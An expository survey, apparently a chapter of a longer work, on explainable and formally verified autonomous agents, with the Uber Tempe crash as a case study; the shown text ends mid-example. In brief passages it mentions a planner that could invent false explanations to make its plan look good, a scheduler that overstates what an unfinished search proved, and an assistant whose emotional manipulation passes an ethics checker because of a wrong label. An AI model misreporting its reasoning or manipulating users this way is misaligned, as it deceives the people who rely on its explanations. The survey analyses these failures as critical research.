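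People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and goals, and a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can explain its own actions in much the same way. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. We can explain his action by his belief that someone was outside or his goal of seeing who it was. A BDI agent typically keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and an explanation program selects from the log. Selection is the hard part because most of what the agent believed at any moment is irrelevant to the question.

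Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, makes the selection with a *goal-plan tree*. The main goal is at the top, smaller goals branch out below it, and each branch ends in actions. Some goals require the agent to do everything below them, and others require it to pick one option. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

| Option | Usable if | Steps | Result |
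|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee | Poor but free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Decent and free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Good but expensive |

### "Why did you get your own card?"

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If somebody asks why it got its own card, Winikoff's algorithm finds that action in the tree and works through the branches above it.

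1. It collects the goals above the action but skips any goal that merely offers a choice, since the option the agent picked is more informative. "I want coffee" tells the listener less than "I want kitchen coffee". Only the kitchen goal remains.
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. These are the conditions on the action and on the branches above it, along with whatever earlier actions required. It leaves out conditions that the agent brought about itself. An agent buying coffee at the shop would not cite being at the shop, because it had just walked there.
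3. At each choice above the action, it looks for options that were unavailable. Ann's absence ruled out the office.
4. At the same choices, it looks for options that were available but that the agent did not take. It reports each of these as a preference, which Winikoff calls a *valuing*.

The answer has six factors:

- Desire: to get kitchen coffee.
- Belief: the agent has its own card.
- Belief: a staff card is available.
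- Belief: Ann is not in her office.
- Preference: its own card over a colleague's.
- Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

The goal and the beliefs come from the structures that the agent used to choose, so that part of the explanation is faithful. The preferences are less reliable because the basic algorithm infers them from which available option the agent took, instead of looking up a stored ranking. If the agent had picked between the two cards at random, the explanation would still include a preference for its own card. Winikoff notes that a designer can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree. The agent could then give a more precise reason, such as that it chose the kitchen because the coffee there is free.

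Some choices involve no preference. A designer can put the options in a fixed order, so that the agent takes the first one whose condition holds. The algorithm then explains the choice by listing the earlier options whose conditions did not hold. It leaves out preferences because the agent never compared options.

### "Instead of a colleague's?"

Six reasons are a lot for a question about a card. If the person asks why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the algorithm finds the point in the tree where those two actions separate. Here it is the goal of getting a staff card. Everything above that point applies equally to both cards, so the algorithm drops the kitchen goal, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference about the shop. It also drops the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person is asking about the first action that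 surprised them. Two factors remain:

- Belief: the agent has its own card.
- Preference: its own card over a colleague's.

These two factors guarantee that if the agent was going to fetch a card, it would fetch its own. They are sufficient to answer the person's question, but not to explain the whole decision, because they don't guarantee that the agent would fetch a card at all.

People often ask why an agent took an action without saying what it might have done instead. The algorithm then considers every action that could have replaced the one in question and includes any factor that bears on at least one of them. In the coffee example, one such action is setting off for the shop, and comparing it with getting the card puts all six factors back in the explanation. The program can give the short answer only when the person names the alternative or the program guesses it.

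Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with settings chosen to resemble a tree that other researchers had built by hand. For every action in every tree, a program simulated a run that included the action, then compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each possible alternative. As full explanations grew past about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, probably because a full explanation includes factors from every level up to the main goal, while a contrastive one stops where the branches leading to the two actions split.

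The test measured only length, and when Winikoff tried both kinds of explanation on people, the results were mixed. Some scenarios from that study show how a contrastive explanation can fail. In one, a drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low and it flies toward a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that the drone flew toward the station instead of charging its battery because it was not at the station. The rescue worker presumably wants to know that the drone left because its battery was low. The filter removed that fact because a low battery is as much a reason to charge as to fly to the charger.

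In another scenario, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." The program had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it *now* needed to hear that the first side was ready. Like the explanation in the previous scenario, this one is faithful to the program's reasoning but doesn't answer the user's question. Winikoff proposes having the user state the alternative, which works if the user has a particular one in mind.

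### Correcting the listener's map

A BDI agent chooses among prewritten plans, whereas a planner, like the planning robot at the gate, composes its own. Each action in the planner's model has preconditions, effects and a cost, and the planner searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

A planner could explain its choice of plan by saying that no better sequence of actions reaches the goal, but that won't satisfy a person who sees what looks like a better one. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes an explanation based only on the machine's own model as a soliloquy. It proposes *model reconciliation*, which looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the machine's plan the best one in that model too.

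Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π\* is the cheapest in its own model, but it may not be in the person's model, M_H. An explanation is a set of corrections E, all taken from the robot's model, such that

C(π\*, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

and the best explanation is the smallest such set.

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building. A robot inside has to reach the laboratory, and its commander outside has the original floor plan. The plan shows a north corridor of 20 meters, a middle corridor of 30 and a south corridor of 50. The robot takes the south corridor, which looks absurd to the commander. The robot's map differs from the floor plan in four ways:

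1. Rubble blocks the north corridor.
2. Rubble blocks the middle corridor.
3. The back wall of a storeroom has a hole in it.
4. The storeroom door is jammed.

If the door worked, there would be a 35-meter route through the storeroom and the hole.

The search starts from the commander's floor plan, where the north corridor is best. It then tries each correction alone. With the north corridor blocked, the middle one becomes best, and the other three corrections leave the north corridor best. Next it tries pairs, and corrections 1 and 2 together make the south corridor best. The robot can therefore explain, "Rubble blocks the north and middle corridors." It doesn't need to mention the storeroom, which the commander had no reason to consider.

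If the commander asks only "Why not the north corridor?", the first correction is enough. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this version, in which the plan has to beat only the alternatives the person names.

The two-part explanation can fail later if another rescuer tells the commander about the hole in the wall, because the storeroom route will then seem better than the south corridor. Including the jammed door in the original explanation would have prevented this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further fact from the robot's model can undo it. Here the shortest monotonic explanation corrects three of the four differences between the robot's model and the commander's.

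Corrections can also be about how the machine works. The Fetch, a robot with a wheeled base and one arm, has to tuck in its arm before it drives. The tucking looks like a wasted step to somebody who doesn't know this, and a single correction ("moving requires a tucked arm") explains it.

### What reconciliation takes for granted

An explanation by model reconciliation is closer to an argument for the plan than to a trace of the planner's search. It is faithful to the extent that every correction comes from the model the planner used. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could generate false explanations that make its plan look good. Even with the restriction, corrections can still be false. If the robot had mistaken plastic sheeting for rubble in its camera image, the explanation would pass the mistake on to the commander.

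Finding the smallest correction can be slow because the search must solve a new planning problem for each candidate set. In four test problems about stacking blocks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix separate steps with continuous change, such as a draining battery, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The paper also questions whether a plan has to be optimal before a machine can explain it.

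The method also requires a model of what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers this requirement unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, since nobody wants to describe everything they believe about the world to a machine. Its robot infers the person's model from dialogue instead. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot offers explanations in rounds and learns about the person's model from each reply. In the corridor example, asking the commander "Which way did you expect?" would be a good start.

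People seem to explain plans this way when they have to be brief. In a second paper that shares the title *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked students to play the robot and mark corrections on a teammate's map. The 12 students who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. Another 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were smallest complete sets. The groups were small. Some students also wrote comparisons of costs, so they may not have thought map corrections were enough.

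In another experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but finding the shortest path on a correct map also takes effort. The method assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect, but this makes its plans less efficient. In the same experiment, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched people's expectations had a cost of 16 and needed no corrections, while a compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one.

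### Explaining an action by its penalty

Sometimes the reason for an action is a rule about how to behave. Langley imagines a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to a hospital. The driver justifies this by saying that saving a life matters more than obeying traffic law. An agent that justified itself this way would need some measure of how serious it is to break each rule.

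*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes an agent that uses penalty points to schedule nurses under 20 policies. The agent is an answer set program that looks for a schedule with the lowest penalty. Leaving a shift understaffed adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, as does splitting up a nurse's weekly days off.

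Suppose a manager asks why Zelda is off on Saturday, February 3. The explanation program adds a constraint that forbids giving her that day off, runs the scheduler again and checks which penalties appear. The new schedule has a 3-point penalty for breaking the policy that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday, so the program reports that policy as the reason. Unlike Winikoff's algorithm, it doesn't have to infer a preference from the choice, because the policy and its penalty are in the program.

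The second example is less convincing. When asked why Howard does not have the day shift on February 8, the program forces him into that shift and searches again. Many schedules are now possible, and the solver can't determine in reasonable time which is best. After five seconds, the program uses the latest schedule found, which moves a nurse called Yanni from a preferred day shift to a night shift. It then reports that *all* possible schedules with Howard on that shift would violate policies. An unfinished search can't establish this. All 12 people in a survey still said the explanation made sense, some after rereading it. Merhout and Inclezan add a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but there might also be a schedule that violates none.

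Even in its sound answer about Zelda, the program can show only that ignoring a preference adds a 3-point penalty, not why the penalty is 3. Merhout and Inclezan explain in their paper that understaffing has a larger penalty because it threatens the hospital's work, and that they chose 3 points for preferences, rather than 1 or 2, to show respect for the nurses' needs. These reasons are missing from the program, just as any information about teeth was missing from MYCIN.

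The schedule depends on the exact penalties. A night shift that needs three nurses and has one carries a penalty of 5 + 2 = 7 points. If the program adds penalties together, as answer set solvers normally do, it will disappoint two nurses (6 points) to fill that shift, but it will leave the shift two nurses short to avoid disappointing three (9 points). A hospital might well object to that trade. Each explanation would correctly name the policies involved, but the manager would have to look at the penalties to find the problem. The coffee agent's explanations have the same limit. They can cite its preference for free coffee over good coffee, but the only reason for that preference is that somebody designed the agent that way.

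### One explainer or several?

The coffee agent is a single program, but a working robot also has cameras, motors and software to run them. An explanation program can't cite a sensor reading it never received. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose sending all of a robot's information to a "Central Executive", which contains a BDI agent that makes the main decisions and an Explainer that answers questions about those decisions. Other components may communicate directly only if they send the Central Executive the same information. The researchers had not yet built the system.

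One example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can draw on the sensor data, the belief that the agent formed from it, and the rule against collisions. It can also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. The picture is useful because the belief may come from a neural network, which the architecture allows for tasks such as recognizing objects. The Explainer can report that the network detected an obstacle, and the operator can look at the picture to check whether there is one.

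In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff gives each component its own recorder and explainer, behind a single interface, because components such as a planner and an image classifier work so differently that they need different methods of explanation. Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop, and learns that there was a car close behind and that no other maneuver was possible. The investigator asks further questions and learns that the image classifier had failed to recognize the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying.

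Separate explainers make it harder to answer "Why didn't you do Y?" The system can record which component chose an action the car took, but for an action the car didn't take, it has to work out which component could have chosen it and what that component would have needed. In the example, all three of the car's components may have contributed to the decision not to stop. A central record makes it easier to bring this information together, but someone still has to decide in advance what to store, since a complete record could be enormous.

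The rover's Explainer would also answer questions about actions the rover has not taken. A safety inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The Explainer would pass the instruction to go to X to the agent as a dry run, find that the plan fails, and report that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. This lets the inspector test a safety rule without putting the rover near the waste. But each dry run covers only one instruction under one set of beliefs, so it would not show the inspector what the rover would do if its map put the drum in the wrong place.

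## Can an agent's reasoning be checked before it acts?

*Model checking* automatically searches all of a system's possible runs for a violation of a stated property, so it covers far more cases than the rover's dry runs.

No computer could check every way a whole aircraft could behave, because its speed, position and surroundings vary continuously. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose in *Verifying autonomous systems* doing this only for the part that makes the important choices.

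### A small agent in charge

In one design, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes the high-level decisions, such as whether to land or divert. Control software, which may contain neural networks, carries out each decision by operating the hardware. Engineers test the hardware in real conditions, study the control software with mathematics and simulation, and verify the agent with model checking.

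Checking an agent's reasoning before it acts is feasible because the agent deals with a limited number of distinct possibilities. An autopilot, for example, works with the exact altitude from moment to moment, but the agent only needs an alert when the aircraft drops below some threshold. Engineers have traditionally modeled discrete choices and continuous motion together as "hybrid automata", which scale poorly. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) therefore separate the decision-making from the continuous motion.

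The agent still has to be small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that an agent's rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but methods of proof don't scale as well. Lower-level software therefore plans the routes, and the agent chooses among them.

Fisher had only anecdotal evidence of how many commercial systems work this way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of design as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often easier to verify while learned ones typically scale better.

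Regulators can also check a separate agent's future choices, which they cannot do with a human pilot. When they certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe.

### Four runs to a runway

Suppose an aircraft's agent receives two reports on the runway as it approaches, one at 5 kilometers and one at 500 meters. It has two rules:

1. At 5 kilometers, if the runway is clear, adopt the goal of landing. Otherwise, go around.
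2. At 500 meters, if the goal is to land, land.

Each report can be "clear" or "occupied", so there are four possible runs:

| Report at 5 km | Report at 500 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Lands |
| Clear | Occupied | Lands |
| Occupied | Clear | Goes around |
| Occupied | Occupied | Goes around |

The property to check is that the agent never lands while it believes the runway is occupied. A model checker tries all four runs and returns a counterexample in which a truck drives onto the runway between the two reports. An engineer who had tested only a runway that stayed clear and one that stayed occupied would have missed the problem. The property holds in every run once rule 2 makes the agent check the runway again and go around if it is occupied.

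Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, expresses the property like this:

□(B occupied → ¬A land)

The box means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes", and A means "the agent performs the action". A belief here is an entry in the agent's store of information. Without the B, the formula would mean that the aircraft never lands on a runway that is actually occupied. Checking the agent's program could not establish this, because the sensor might miss the truck.

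Two yes-or-no reports give 4 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Model checkers save work by recognizing states they have already visited, but the growth in combinations is the main reason to keep the agent small.

### Checking the program that will run

Many model checkers search an abstract model of a program, which engineers have to build first. If the model leaves out a mistake in the program, the check won't find it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster search the program itself instead.

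They write their agents in GWENDOLEN, a programming language for BDI agents. Like the coffee agent's options, a GWENDOLEN plan has conditions and a list of steps. It also has a triggering event, such as a new goal or belief. In each cycle, the agent takes in perceptions and messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out a step.

Their checker is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It extends an existing model checker for Java, which GWENDOLEN runs on, so that properties can mention an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. To simulate the outside world, the engineers work out which perceptions the program could receive and supply them at random. AJPF follows every branch of each random choice, so it tries all the combinations, including some that would never occur in reality. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this checking happens off-line, so it doesn't slow down the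 agent in operation.

A failed proof can reveal bugs in an agent. One agent controlled a satellite that had to return to its path after a broken fuel line pushed it off course. An attempt to prove that it would always do so revealed several bugs. One was that a message requesting a new position during the repair could leave the satellite trying to move to two places at once.

The team also checked an unmanned aircraft's agent against three of the Rules of the Air. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if it meets another head-on. Another requires it to make only left turns near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. Writing rules as formulas can expose conflicts between them. Under the paper's formulas for these two rules, an aircraft that meets another head-on while already turning near an aerodrome must both turn right and not turn right.

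Some properties hold only under assumptions about the rest of the machine. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that a rubble-lifting robot that receives a message about a trapped person will eventually believe that the person is free, provided its attempts to free someone always end with it believing that the rubble is clear. Nobody can prove that the robot will actually free the person, because the rubble might never clear. Engineers have to support the assumption some other way, such as by testing the robot's arm and sensors.

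### Choosing the least bad plan

Pilots are supposed to break the Rules of the Air when lives depend on it, so an agent that only follows rules isn't enough. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that selects plans according to an ethical policy. They showed they could prove it chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

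*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues on the same approach, works through three cases. The agent normally uses plans that obey the rules. If it has no suitable plan, or has tried its plans without success, it requests new ones from a planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might break, and each principle has a numerical rank that is higher when breaking it is more serious. The agent prefers the plan whose worst breach is least serious. If the worst breaches tie, it compares the rest.

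In one case, an aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. It has three options:

| Landing site | Principles the plan might break, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Don't damage critical infrastructure (4), don't hit objects on the ground (3), obey the low-flying rule (2), don't damage own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Don't hit people (5), obey the low-flying rule (2) |
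| Empty public road | Don't damage critical infrastructure (4), obey the low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people has the most serious breach. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but that field also has a breach at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

The model checking covered a different case, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three options: a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4); and an emergency landing, which has the same collision risk and might break two other principles. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches the turn, the agent returns to base.

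AJPF explored every order in which these plans could be tried, with the intruder able to appear or disappear at any point. For each of the four principles, it proved that if the chosen plan would break that principle, every other untried plan would break one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

Those four properties don't quite show that the agent picks the best plan. They would also hold for an agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base, because both risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say further properties of the same kind can establish the full result. They call the work preliminary and leave open how well the method scales.

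The proof also takes the ranks as given, so it would not catch an error in them. In the paper's remaining case, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right toward a member of staff, or continue toward a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft has the most serious rank, 4, and damaging the agent's own aircraft has the mildest, 1, so the agent turns left. But the program printed in the paper reverses these numbers. Under the paper's definition, an agent with the printed ranks would drive at the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the most ethical plan. The reversal is presumably a mistake in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left.

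In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher use *verification* to mean checking that a system matches its specification and *validation* to mean checking that it meets real needs. If the specification reversed the ranks, the system would pass verification but fail validation. It is unclear how to validate a system's ethics. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), they note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution and argue that asking stakeholders for their values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

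### From traffic law to formulas

Traffic laws are already written down, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to translate them into logic. Some rules translate directly. For example, "Always stay within the speed limit" becomes □(speed ≤ limit), and software can reject any planned path that violates it.

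Other rules contain words that no sensor can measure. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the car ahead. The survey describes how Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to make this precise, using court decisions and standard formulas. One such formula is a German rule of thumb that the gap in meters should be half the speedometer reading in kilometers per hour. In simplified form:

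□(following → gap ≥ speed / 2)

At 100 km/h, the gap has to be at least 50 meters. The two-second rule, another common threshold, would require about 56 meters. A car following at 53 meters has a "sufficient" gap under the first threshold but not the second. Some temporal logics can report the margin, here about 3 meters above the first threshold and below the second, which is more informative than a yes or no. But they can't determine which threshold a court would accept.

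Researchers have also based thresholds on how people drive. Yu and colleagues analyzed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car typically has to move sideways before it interferes with another. McLachlan and colleagues allow a 5% tolerance on speed limits because that matches real enforcement. These choices are sensible, but each replaces a legal judgment with a number, so a proof of compliance shows only that the car meets the chosen threshold.

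Exceptions make the rules harder to formalize. If another driver cuts in 20 meters ahead, the automated car immediately violates the gap formula, though it has done nothing wrong. The formula needs an exception for recent cut-ins and a time limit for restoring the gap. Manas and Paschke handle such cases by layering exceptions on a base rule. For example, a base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits it for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". That phrase is about as vague as "sufficient distance", so it also needs a definition.

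Another approach, the *rulebook*, ranks the rules so that a car may break a minor one to obey a more important one, much like the aircraft's ranking of principles. The right order can depend on the country. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, note that German law at the time barred drivers from speeding even to save a life, on the grounds that speeding endangers somebody else. An agent that reasoned like Langley's driver, who runs red lights to get a friend to the hospital, would need a different ranking under that law.

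Most of the research covers only part of the law, such as the rules for highway driving. Manas and colleagues consider it daunting to encode all the traffic laws of even one jurisdiction and keep the encoding up to date. Rare situations in which several obscure rules interact are especially hard to check because the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Right given its beliefs

Even with a perfect set of traffic formulas, a proof about the agent would cover only what it does given its beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit, arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can prove what an action's effects will be. They also point out that we judge people in a similar way, considering their behavior safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could. On this view, the most important thing to prove is that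 an agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous action.

The comparison with people has limits, though. We don't excuse a driver who sincerely believed the road was empty but hadn't looked. If a machine's beliefs come from a neural network that often makes mistakes, knowing that the machine acted correctly on them isn't very reassuring.

Ethical rules have the same weakness. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that compares actions by the ethical properties they violate. In one example, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user toward a decision. The program would normally reject this as manipulation, but if another component has labeled the behavior non-manipulative, the program can reason correctly and still approve it.

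### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's recorded data to reconstruct how it had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
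|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |

The system did not predict at any of these times that Herzberg would enter the car's path. One reason is that whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes.

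The software also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it continually classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' summary: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

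The car was traveling at almost 45 mph. A rough calculation from the system's braking limits suggests that the car needed about 42 meters to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. It could therefore still have stopped 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the bicycle would stay in the left lane. The system recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

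Even then the system did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because of concerns that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the crash's severity. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

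The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its log shows why it did not brake at 2.5 seconds. The system had detected a bicycle in the left lane and predicted that it would continue along that lane, and it braked only for objects that would enter the car's path. This explanation is faithful and, given the system's rules, sufficient. But its premises were false, and the system had little basis for them because it had just changed its classification several times. The log was still valuable because it let investigators trace the false prediction to the discarded tracking history.

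Uber's system wasn't a verified BDI agent, so we can only guess what model checking would have found. One property to check would be that the system brakes or steers away whenever it believes an object will enter the car's path. The system had no such belief 2.5 seconds before impact, so it did not violate the property then. By 1.2 seconds it had the belief but did not act on it, so a check might have drawn attention to the suppressed braking. It was then too late to avoid the crash, though hard braking could have reduced the speed of impact.

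Checking the tracking software might have helped more. The system was designed to discard an object's history when its label changed, and engineers could have tested this against a sequence of changing labels. But someone would first have had to anticipate that a person might be repeatedly misclassified as other things.

### Watching the assumptions

One way to deal with false beliefs is to keep checking a proof's assumptions while the machine runs, using a program called a *run-time monitor*. In Tempe, a monitor could have compared the successive positions of any object that the system predicted would stay still. Herzberg was walking across the road, so her positions would soon have contradicted that prediction, however the software labeled her.

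Farrell and colleagues describe monitors on a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the system, including choosing a good grasping point and avoiding collisions. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Tests on physical hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

A monitor can have bugs, though Rizaldi and colleagues, cited by Manas and colleagues, proved that their program for checking traffic rules was correct. Two other problems are harder. A monitor covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and a sensitive monitor raises false alarms. A car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there is also dangerous, which was the reason for Uber's one-second delay.

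An alarm also isn't much use unless the machine has something safe to do next. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a drone inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS, which should retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. Engineers can sometimes verify a fallback in advance, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster did for the satellite. They proved that, even if its thrusters might fail beyond repair, the satellite would eventually either believe it was on its path for good or have told ground control about the problem.

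Uber's main fallback was the operator. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one and turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. After the crash, it restored the second operator and made Volvo's braking available again. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

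### Certifying each layer

A regulator has to put all this evidence together. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers:

- **Reactions** are low-level responses, such as an autopilot keeping an aircraft stable. Engineers can analyze them with a mathematical model of the expected environment.
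- **Rules** cover normal operation, such as the Rules of the Air. Model checking can show whether the agent's decisions follow them.
- **Principles** are priorities for situations that the rules did not anticipate, such as the ranking that sends an aircraft toward an empty road instead of a field with people.

Keeping the layers separate makes it easier to find what needs fixing. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The first car probably needs better sign recognition or a corrected map. A regulator would have to decide whether the second car's priorities were acceptable. Existing standards did not assess a system's reasons in this way.

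Even in a layered system, the agent depends on perception, so regulators also need evidence about how often the software below the agent mistakes a person for something else. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's method doesn't assess the accuracy of a system's beliefs, which they treat as a separate analysis.

Fisher and colleagues suggest deciding what to require of a machine by starting with how we license people to do the same job. They include both the abilities that examiners test and those that examiners take for granted, which are easy to overlook. For example, a driving examiner doesn't need to ask whether a candidate knows that a woman pushing a bicycle is a person, or that she might keep walking.

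## Are explicit rules always easy to understand?

People wrote most of the rules described so far, but a program can also learn rules by searching past cases for conditions that predict an outcome. The result may be a *decision tree*, which tests one condition at a time and branches on the result, a *decision list*, which tries rules in a fixed order and applies the first one whose conditions hold, or a *decision set*, whose rules have no order. Anyone can print and read such a model, so it seems a good choice when people need to know the reasons for a decision.

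### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that areas such as criminal justice and healthcare need models that are interpretable from the start. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then explain its outputs with a second method. Rudin thinks this is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

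*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case. It defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a human to understand. Machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements, but in a high-stakes decision even one false positive may be too many. During the 2018 California wildfires, for example, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's black box. The paper questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and notes that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

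Tests of after-the-fact explanations support Rudin's worry. A popular tool called Anchor explains a prediction with a rule that is supposed to hold whatever the values of the other features. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports a logical check of these rules on five data sets. More than 80% of the rules were incorrect on four data sets, and 3% were incorrect on the fifth. A rule counted as incorrect if some input satisfied it but got a different prediction. The check allowed every combination of feature values, including some that may never occur, and a later study that excluded some impossible inputs had less negative results on average. Even so, such a rule could badly mislead a loan applicant. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation that fits both a declined application and an approved one.

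Rudin's remedy depends on people being able to get a good explanation by reading the model. Marques-Silva and several colleagues dispute that they can, using a mathematical definition of what a good explanation must contain.

### Abductive explanations

Suppose a classifier κ takes m features and outputs a class. For one case, with feature values v₁ to vₘ, it outputs class c. A set of features X is sufficient for that output if, for every possible input x,

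(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

A set of features X passes the sufficiency test from the first section if the output stays the same when we keep those features at their actual values and change the others however we like. An *abductive explanation* is a set that passes this test but would fail it if we removed any feature.

A program can find an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and testing them one at a time, dropping a feature if the remaining values still guarantee the output. This takes only one check per feature, but each check has to cover every possible input. The result is "smallest" only in the sense that no other feature can be dropped, so one case can have several abductive explanations of different sizes.

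### Unnecessary steps on a path

Suppose the delivery robot uses this decision tree before it leaves the depot:

1. Is the battery low? If so, wait. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is there a storm? If so, wait. If not, leave.

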